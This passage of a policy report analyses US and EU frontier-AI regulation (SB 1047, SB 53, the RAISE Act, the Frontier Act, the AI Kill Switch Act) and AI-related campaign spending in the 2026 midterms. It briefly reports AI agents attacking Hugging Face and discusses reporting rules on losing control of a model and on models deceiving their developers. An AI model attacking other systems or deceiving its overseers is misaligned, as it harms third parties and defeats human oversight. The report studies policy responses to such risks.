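| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | Partly: "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" | Yes |
| Limit penalties before any harm occurs | Mostly, though the Attorney General could still seek court orders | Yes |
| Make the quality of a plan count toward liability after a catastrophe | Yes | No such rule |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers | No new regulator |
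| Drop the duty to charge uniform prices for computing and models | Yes | No such duty |
| Drop the duty on cloud providers to check large customers | No | No such duty |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, still 72 hours | Yes, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly | Yes |
| Have companies publish a redacted plan | Yes | Yes |

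There is good evidence that Anthropic caused some of the August changes. The committee amended the bill three weeks after the letter, and several changes closely matched its requests. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version it had proposed.

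Others besides Anthropic also asked for changes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, listed the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He attributed the removal of uniform pricing to feedback from start-ups and larger companies. He also described a new exemption, which freed anyone who spent less than $10 million on modifying an existing model from duties under the bill, as protection for open-source developers, who release models for others to download and modify. Anthropic had proposed a similar threshold, so it and the open-source developers could both claim some credit. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that legislators had already amended the bill in June to reassure open-source developers.

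Wiener and the co-sponsors also moved away from Anthropic's position on some points. The August text let a state agency write binding rules for auditors, where the earlier version had allowed only guidance, and expanded the oversight board from five members to nine. Anthropic complained to Newsom that the audit arrangements were complicated and ambiguous.

### What the concessions bought

The amendments brought little new support. Anthropic said the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but it wasn't certain and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill in its letter. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and warning that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024),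 Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions.

Other opponents also held firm. Meta's state policy manager had called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", and Meta declined to comment on the amendments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment. Eight California Democrats in Congress urged a veto on the day of the committee vote. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged four days later that the text had become more flexible, but still saw substantial problems. The trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups also asked Newsom for a veto. They objected in part to a concession made to another opponent, which reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, to a feasibility study.

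*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum" a week before legislators weakened it.

The Senate approved a stronger version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly later passed a weakened version by 49 to 15, and the Senate gave it final approval by 29 to 9. Opposition grew even though the bill had become milder, probably because the companies had started to campaign against it in earnest.

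Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it took no account of whether a system would be used for critical decisions or in other high-risk settings.

That reasoning makes it hard to credit either OpenAI or Anthropic with the outcome. Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. None of Anthropic's amendments addressed his objection, and Anthropic had praised the bill for concentrating on large developers. His objection most closely matches the position of the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which later described their position on SB 1047 as concern about the danger from small developers. A bill covering small developers would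 have burdened many more of their members, so the argument was more useful to them as grounds for a veto than as a proposal.

Newsom's veto message was also a public justification, so he may have left out some of his reasons. He was under pressure from the state's most important industry and from prominent members of his own party.

### How SB 53 became law

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. Meanwhile, Wiener introduced SB 53, which at first contained only the least disputed parts of the old bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, these were whistleblower protections and the CalCompute cluster. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May 2025.

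In June the working group recommended rules on transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener then expanded the bill to match them. Encode AI, again a co-sponsor, said the new text turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. The other co-sponsors were Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project.

The expanded bill passed the Assembly's privacy committee 10–0 in July, and legislators then cut it back to satisfy its opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the cuts. The most important were these:

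- Outside audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The strictest duties now applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to update which developers the law covers.
- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. They would send summaries to the state in confidence.

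The committee attributes these cuts to "opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless amended. Three of those associations thanked Wiener for the improvements and asked for further changes, including 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine. The working group's advice does not easily explain the removal of audits, because the committee notes that independent audits fitted the group's emphasis on outside evaluation.

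The trade associations sent a letter about the bill on 12 July, and the committee's account is about the bill's registered opponents, which did not include the super PAC Leading the Future. The super PAC could also have added to the pressure, because the last cuts did not appear until 5 September.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on the Monday after those amendments, becoming the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It still wanted parts of the bill to be stronger, and said that regulators should be able to update the rules and that developers should give more detail about their tests. The first of these is close to the power the Attorney General had just lost, so Anthropic probably didn't ask for that cut.

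Still, SB 53 fits eight of Anthropic's nine requests from 2024 in the table, including the exact 15-day deadline for incident reports. It lacks only liability after a catastrophe, the request that could have cost a company a great deal of money. In August 2024 Anthropic had told Newsom that incentives to make safety plans effective were essential, because with transparency alone a company could publish a very weak plan and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". A year later it supported SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. The law lets the state fine a company for breaking its own plan, but the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to that rule.

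OpenAI instead asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a company as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own, which gives OpenAI part of what it asked for.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8. On 24 September Encode AI (2025) and a coalition mostly of children's and parents' groups urged Newsom to sign it. They argued that California had waited too long to regulate social media and could avoid repeating the mistake with AI. These groups gave the bill supporters with no particular interest in extinction risk. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

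In the law's first year, its duty to report did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because legislators had compromised by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A loss of control over a model now counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception.

The more than 50 registered supporters of SB 53 include the Future of Life Institute, several labour unions, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI are not among them, and none of the three sponsored either bill. Among groups that don't build AI, mainly those with moderate demands shaped California's law.

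### New York, Illinois and the argument over audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. Like SB 53, it required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it gave them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Its fines were also far higher, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats.

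Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and asked for a federal law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The sequence of events suggests that California's compromise set the upper limit for New York's fines. Once Newsom had signed a law with a maximum fine of $1 million, companies could ask Hochul for the same terms and present the request as a matter of consistency between states. The trade associations that won the cut in Sacramento may therefore have influenced New York's law too.

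Other bills address the audits that California dropped. Illinois SB 315 calls for annual outside audits of frontier developers. California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that analysed both of Wiener's bills.

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, takes a more market-based approach. The state would approve private expert bodies, which would certify AI developers that met their safety standards. The version McNerney introduced in 2025 also gave certified developers some legal protection if they were sued for harm. Fathom's *Open Letter*, from scholars who support the bill, calls the framework novel and promising.

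Anthropic's letter to Newsom in August 2024 listed private regulators among several ways to give companies stronger incentives. Academics had already proposed the idea, so the letter doesn't show that Anthropic inspired SB 813. The bill's design also risks regulatory capture. If developers can choose who certifies them, a certifier with strict standards may lose customers to a lenient one, so the state would have to police the certifiers closely.

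### The fight over federal pre-emption

The state laws matter only as long as the federal government doesn't pre-empt them, meaning override them with a federal law or action on the same matter. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years.

The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025) credits the vote with clearing the way for states to act. The vote is weak evidence of any one group's influence, because the moratorium's opponents included AI safety campaigners, children's groups, state officials from both parties, and Dario Amodei, who had argued against it in The New York Times. The margin also exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the senator who had championed the moratorium,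 voted to remove it after a compromise failed.

After the Senate refused to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) says the order told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to consider withholding grants from states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order "can't block states". Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and his counterparts in 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

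Technology companies kept pressing for a single national standard, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported in May that they were increasingly lobbying Congress to override state laws. One analyst warned that every new state law would make an override harder. If he was right, passing SB 53 and the RAISE Act gave their sponsors some bargaining power in Washington.

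Congress had two main drafts by June. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains. The other was a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years, it would freeze state laws on how companies develop AI, though states could still regulate how people use it.

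The Obernolte–Trahan draft borrowed heavily from California's SB 53. It applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, required them to publish a "frontier AI framework", and defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same phrase and the same three numbers. The draft also restored what California had cut, requiring independent audits every six months and setting fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The groups that sponsored SB 53 had therefore helped write a template for federal law, although the draft would have suspended parts of SB 53 itself.

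Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group found the draft too weak to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". For supporters of state laws, the risk of such a deal is that the federal audits would expire after three years, along with the freeze on state laws, and until then no state could respond to new problems.

### The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

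Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July with four other sponsors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a bill that goes well beyond transparency. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that defied the order would face civil or criminal penalties.

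That power is a limited version of the off switch MIRI wants governments to have. It would let an official stop one company in an emergency, but the race would continue and foreign competitors would carry on. There is no sign that the idea came from MIRI in particular. The Hugging Face attack earlier that month also gave legislators a reason to want such a power.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, puts the duty on companies instead, requiring them to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, which could include cutting off users' access. SB 1047 had contained a similar duty two years earlier, and SB 53 left it out. Lieu publicly accepted the campaigners' concern long before the incidents of 2026 by signing the 2023 statement on extinction. It is unclear from his signature whether they persuaded him or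 he already agreed.

Neither bill had passed by December 2026, but the November elections changed their prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement.

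Trahan's change to pre-emption would make federal law the minimum standard for developers, whereas the June draft made it the most that any state could demand. California could keep the parts of SB 53 that were stricter than federal law and could pass stronger laws. Companies that wanted a single national standard would no longer get one, which gives them a reason to oppose a bill they might have accepted in June. Fifty-six Democratic senators would also need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, and Trump could still veto the bill.

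### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Companies and campaigners had already fought over similar questions in Brussels. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. In August, the Future of Life Institute argued that the law should cover them. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 did more than any campaign to persuade politicians of this, and the European Parliament added rules for such models in 2023.

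OpenAI lobbied on the same text. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Parliament's version did not classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and some of its other wording matched amendments OpenAI had proposed.

The companies came closest to a larger victory that November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of the most capable models regulate themselves. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding rules. The proposal failed, and the final law requires developers of every general-purpose model to disclose information about it. Developers must also assess and reduce serious risks from models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold.

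A code of practice explains how developers can comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with advice from about a thousand participants. MIRI's researchers joined the working groups. This is the clearest case of MIRI taking part in detailed work on a regulation, but with so many contributors, any one clause would be very hard to trace to MIRI. The large developers had better access because they got separate workshops with the experts drafting the text. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised this in 2025 as privileged treatment.

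OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the finished code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but a developer that breaks the law behind it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Commission's power to impose these fines was due to begin in August 2026. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, so European rules kept a form of the outside scrutiny that California removed.

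### Did companies weaken the laws or make them passable?

| Measure | Main sponsors | Companies' position | Main change | Result by December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Wiener; Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Anthropic lukewarm after amendments; OpenAI opposed | Lost its new regulator and most penalties before harm | Vetoed | None |
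| SB 53 | Wiener; Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Anthropic in favour; trade associations against or asking for changes | Lost audits; maximum fine cut by 90% | In force | Fines up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Bores and Gounardes | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Maximum fines cut by 90% | In force from January 2027 | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
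| Frontier Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Industry wanted national pre-emption | Trahan reworking its pre-emption clause | Pending | Would allow suspension of development |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | European Commission and Parliament | Most large developers signed the code; Meta refused | Survived a push for self-regulation | In force | Fines up to 3% of turnover |

Companies and their trade associations weakened the American state laws. In California, the privacy committee's analysis lists what legislators cut from SB 53 after the committee passed it, and attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns. The documents don't show whether the laws would have passed if they hadn't been weakened.

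The legislature passed SB 1047 and SB 53 by similar votes. SB 1047 got 29 votes in the Senate and 49 in the Assembly, and SB 53 got 29 and 45. Legislators passed SB 1047, the stronger bill, even though OpenAI, Meta and much of Silicon Valley opposed it. Defenders of the companies can point out that SB 53, the bill that became law, was also the one Anthropic firmly supported, but industry support can have been decisive only with Newsom.

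Even there, his own working group is at least as good an explanation. He had said in his veto message that he wanted rules based on evidence, he chose the group's experts, and SB 53 followed many of their recommendations. Anthropic's endorsement may have reassured him that a leading developer could accept the law, but it came only three weeks before he signed, when the text was nearly final.

Nothing shows that Newsom would have vetoed the July version. The experts he chose had favoured independent evaluation, and in his veto message he had called for "severe consequences for bad actors", which is hard to reconcile with a maximum fine of $1 million. He may have signed only because legislators removed the audits, or he might have signed the bill with audits included. Drafts and letters can't settle this, but testimony from his staff about what he would have accepted could.

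MIRI had predicted that ordinary political bargaining would turn any law meant to prevent extinction into an ineffective compromise. California's SB 53 partly supports that prediction, since nothing in it would stop a company from building superintelligence. But within a year, members of Congress from both parties had taken its definitions, put the audits back and added a power to suspend development. The AI incidents and rapid progress of 2026 were probably the main cause, but legislators also had a law ready to copy because moderate groups had accepted a weak one.

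## Public opinion, elections and campaign money

Most Americans say AI is bad for society, but in 2026 more of them worried about hacking and jobs than about extinction. The midterm elections that November were the first in which groups spent heavily both for and against AI regulation. Anthropic, an AI company, was the biggest known donor on the pro-regulation side.

### What people fear

Polls in 2026 regularly found more people against AI than for it. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 54% of 1,001 registered voters had an unfavourable opinion of AI and 43% a favourable one. In NBC's exit poll for the November elections, two-thirds of voters said AI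 would do society more harm than good, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit.

These figures don't reliably show a rising trend, because the questions differed and the exit poll covered only people who voted. Two other polls seem to show the opposite trend, but that comparison isn't reliable either, because they sampled different groups. In November 2025, 37% of registered voters called AI a good thing for society, according to Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* Eleven months later, 42% of adults said so in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

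Polls that repeat a question give better evidence of change. Americans grew more concerned about AI's effect on the environment in the year to September 2026, according to an AP-NORC poll cited in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* found that the share of voters who expect AI to change how people live "a lot" rose from 43% in 2023 to 53% in March 2026. But neither question was about losing control of AI.

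The ABC poll is more useful for judging MIRI's message because it covered several dangers separately. In it, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 62% a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. Rising inequality followed at 54%, and human extinction was last at 33%. A third of adults is still a large group, given that MIRI's advisers thought the extinction claim would sound weird.

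Fox's March poll found more concern about a related danger, with 52% of voters extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. People can be very concerned about a disaster they think unlikely, which may explain much of the difference.

The two polls also differ on which party worries more. In March, 58% of Republicans were concerned about AI taking control, a higher share than among voters as a whole. In October, only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. The difference may be due to the wording, or Republicans may have been following President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax". If they were following him, the subject is becoming partisan, which would be bad for MIRI and ControlAI because a treaty or a veto override would need votes from both parties.

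More people support regulating AI than fear it will cause extinction. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These answers are at least as consistent with the moderate groups' demands for audits and disclosure as with a halt.

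### Whether AI decided votes

Polls taken around the election differ widely on how much AI mattered. In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last in his post-election survey, with 1% of voters saying it drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

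Both results can be true, because a voter may consider half a dozen issues major but name only one as decisive. NBC's question about the country's most important problem offered six choices, and AI wasn't among them. The economy led with 39%, followed by the state of democracy with 33%, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans.

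CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also says data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this isn't independent confirmation, because NBC, CBS and four other news organisations planned to share a single survey in 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*. Some outlets described the 56% as the share of voters influenced by "AI and data centers", which overstates how much the result was about AI.

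Voters opposed data centres just as firmly when they voted on them directly. The side against development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and permit rules. The results are therefore weaker evidence of national opinion than the total suggests.

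Most people who oppose data centres give local reasons. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres near their homes, the researchers reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Someone who objects to the noise may be content if the company builds elsewhere, which wouldn't slow the race to superintelligence. But CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good were also the ones opposed to a data centre nearby, so the two subjects aren't entirely separate.

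The researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that the industry's unpopularity hurt Republicans. It may have, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether people chose a candidate because of data centres or adopted the views on data centres of a candidate they already liked.

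### Extinction as a public message

Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME is MIRI's best-known attempt to put its full message to the public. It drew readers and, according to Stewart in MIRI's newsletter, prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

An experiment could show whether the article changed anyone's mind, which page views and press questions don't. A researcher could randomly assign people to read either the article or something unrelated, then ask everyone the same questions, ideally again a few weeks later. If a third of the comparison group saw a high risk of extinction, the experiment would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point rise.

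Ordinary polls are poor substitutes because two polls of 1,000 people, one before and one after, would miss a 5-point rise about a third of the time and couldn't show what caused it. The ABC poll came about a year after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then the documentary *The AI Doc* had also come out and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The poll's 33% figure is therefore not evidence that the book or the film changed public opinion.

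Campaign strategists mostly chose subjects other than extinction. According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), summarising a Politico investigation, supporters of regulation succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday concerns about jobs, children's safety online and data centres. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, and another 387 attacked big technology companies.

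Their opponents often left AI out of their advertisements. Leading the Future, the super PAC that fights AI regulation, ran advertisements about the cost of living and immigration. One called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*.

These choices show what professionals believed would win votes in 2026. They are evidence against using extinction as an election slogan, but weaker evidence against MIRI's strategy, because MIRI is trying to convince legislators and the public that the danger is real. That can matter even if it doesn't decide an election.

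The extinction argument did reach some politicians. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. He attributed the warning to AI's developers, not to campaigners. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, also said in Newsweek's webinar that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had added to voters' anxiety. People inside AI companies have therefore probably shaped public fear too, sometimes without meaning to help the case for regulation.

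### The two campaign networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised backing. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat candidates the industry disliked. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, said Leading the Future had forced supporters of regulation to respond.

Both networks have separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans. Leading the Future uses Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Much of Public First's money comes through a nonprofit, Public First Action.

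The table combines Bloomberg's post-election figures, the fundraising totals Scripps News reported in the autumn, and the donations listed in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A light national standard that overrides state laws | Stricter rules, and no federal override of state laws |
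| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, $50 million together; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Public First's spending figure is self-reported, and federal records show less spending by both sides. Using those records, Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million from industry-backed super PACs and $44.4 million from those that favour regulation, up to 6 November. The second total includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups outside Public First that attack candidates close to the AI industry. The records cover only spending for or against federal candidates, so they would leave out, for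 example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the election for governor of Florida. On either count, supporters of regulation spent more than their opponents.

Neither network was among the biggest spenders in American politics that year. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Why a win rate is not an effect

Leading the Future won about 85% of its races, but it mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway, so its record is compatible with having had no effect. As an invented example, suppose that without the super PAC's help, 44 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning and the other four had a 50% chance. About 44 of them would be expected to win, which is more than the 41 Bloomberg counted.

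The close races are more informative. Gage identifies three competitive general elections that Leading the Future chose to enter, and its candidates lost all three. The most expensive was for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which cites TechCrunch. She lost with 46.5% of the vote.

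Fairshake's record in 2024 shows that win rates are not very informative. It won 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, also about 85%, but its wins included nine battleground races in the House and three in the Senate. It also spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown won back a Senate seat in 2026 after campaigning against data centres.

Public First's lower win rate is just as uninformative, because a candidate's party was a far better guide to the result than which AI network had supported them. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. Gage lists Democrats Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania among Public First's winners. Four of its Republicans lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in the primaries,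 beat Republican Scott Singer, whom Public First backed.

The same caution applies to the most impressive record of the election, that of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. All ten candidates they targeted lost (11 if Ohio senator Jon Husted, whom both groups targeted, is counted twice). Nine of the ten were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The best evidence that the groups had an effect is the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. The swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, though he may have had other weaknesses.

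Both of the larger networks put most of their effort into primaries. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely withdrew direct support from candidates in the general election. Focusing on primaries was a sensible use of money, since fewer people vote in them and those voters can't choose simply by party. It also makes the November results a poor test of what either network achieved.

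### The Bores primary

The most important contest between the two sides was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran and lost. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Supporters of regulation spent $19 million to help him, including $15 million from Public First. Anthropic employees had also given his campaign $168,500 by February.

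Outspending the industry by more than two to one wasn't enough to elect Bores, a well-known supporter of AI regulation. His loss doesn't show that voters rejected his views on AI. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the federal immigration agency. Bores replied that he had left because of that work. The spending totals alone can't show whether the $8 million spent against him caused his defeat or he lost to a stronger candidate.

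His defeat could still have influenced other politicians. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in February that members of both parties feared a repeat of what Fairshake had done. This kind of influence is very hard to measure, because win rates don't count legislators who quietly drop a bill to avoid being the next target.

But Leading the Future also lost support over its attack on Bores. OpenAI employees objected strongly after the race, and the company's president, Brockman, backed out of giving the group another $25 million. In October the group's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he wouldn't give again. If the employees' objections caused Brockman's decision, staff at an AI company deprived the campaign against regulation of about three times MIRI's annual budget. That would be an example of insider influence, but through employees opposing their own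 president's politics rather than through the company's safety research.

### Small budgets and shared donors

MIRI's 2026 budget was roughly $8 million, about what Leading the Future spent against Bores alone. Public First spent nearly eight times MIRI's budget on the midterms, and Anthropic's $40 million would cover that budget for five years. ControlAI, with at most about 15 staff, is also small compared with either network.

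MIRI's charitable status bars it from backing candidates, so it couldn't have competed in these elections even with more money. So when politicians considered in 2026 how opposing regulation could hurt them in elections, much of the money they had to take into account came from Anthropic and its employees.

MIRI and ControlAI, the two groups that most want to stop frontier AI, have both taken money from early investors in Anthropic, which builds it. Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI its largest disclosed recent donation, and Jaan Tallinn has funded ControlAI. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as another participant. Guardrails Alliance also raises money from AI industry employees, as well as from teachers' unions.

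Critics say this money makes advocacy a tool of the industry. Bloomberg describes both election networks as "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money". Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, suspects that some AI leaders ask for regulation but hope for very little of it, and will support both parties to ensure that outcome.

This criticism is strongest against Public First. Half of its money came from Anthropic, and in the main dispute in Congress, both oppose a federal law that would override the states. Stricter rules would bind Anthropic too, as Public First's defenders can point out, but the company could go on building frontier AI under all of them. Anthropic's donations therefore made it safer for politicians to support regulation but did little to bring about a halt.

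The criticism is much weaker against MIRI. MIRI committed itself to seeking a halt in January 2024, two years before it disclosed Moskovitz's gift, so the gift can't be the reason for that position. A stronger concern is that a group might soften its demands in future to keep a large donor. Observers can check for this by watching whether the group's demands change.

### The new Congress

The election gave Democrats control of both chambers and brought in several people with experience regulating AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with help from Public First. Representative Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, is now in the majority. He said protecting Americans' jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the House.

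Some winners may disappoint the donors who paid for their advertisements. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds in his successful campaign for governor of Florida, but he ended up backing state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". Even so, donations can help a group get meetings with legislators, and blocking a law takes far fewer allies than passing one.

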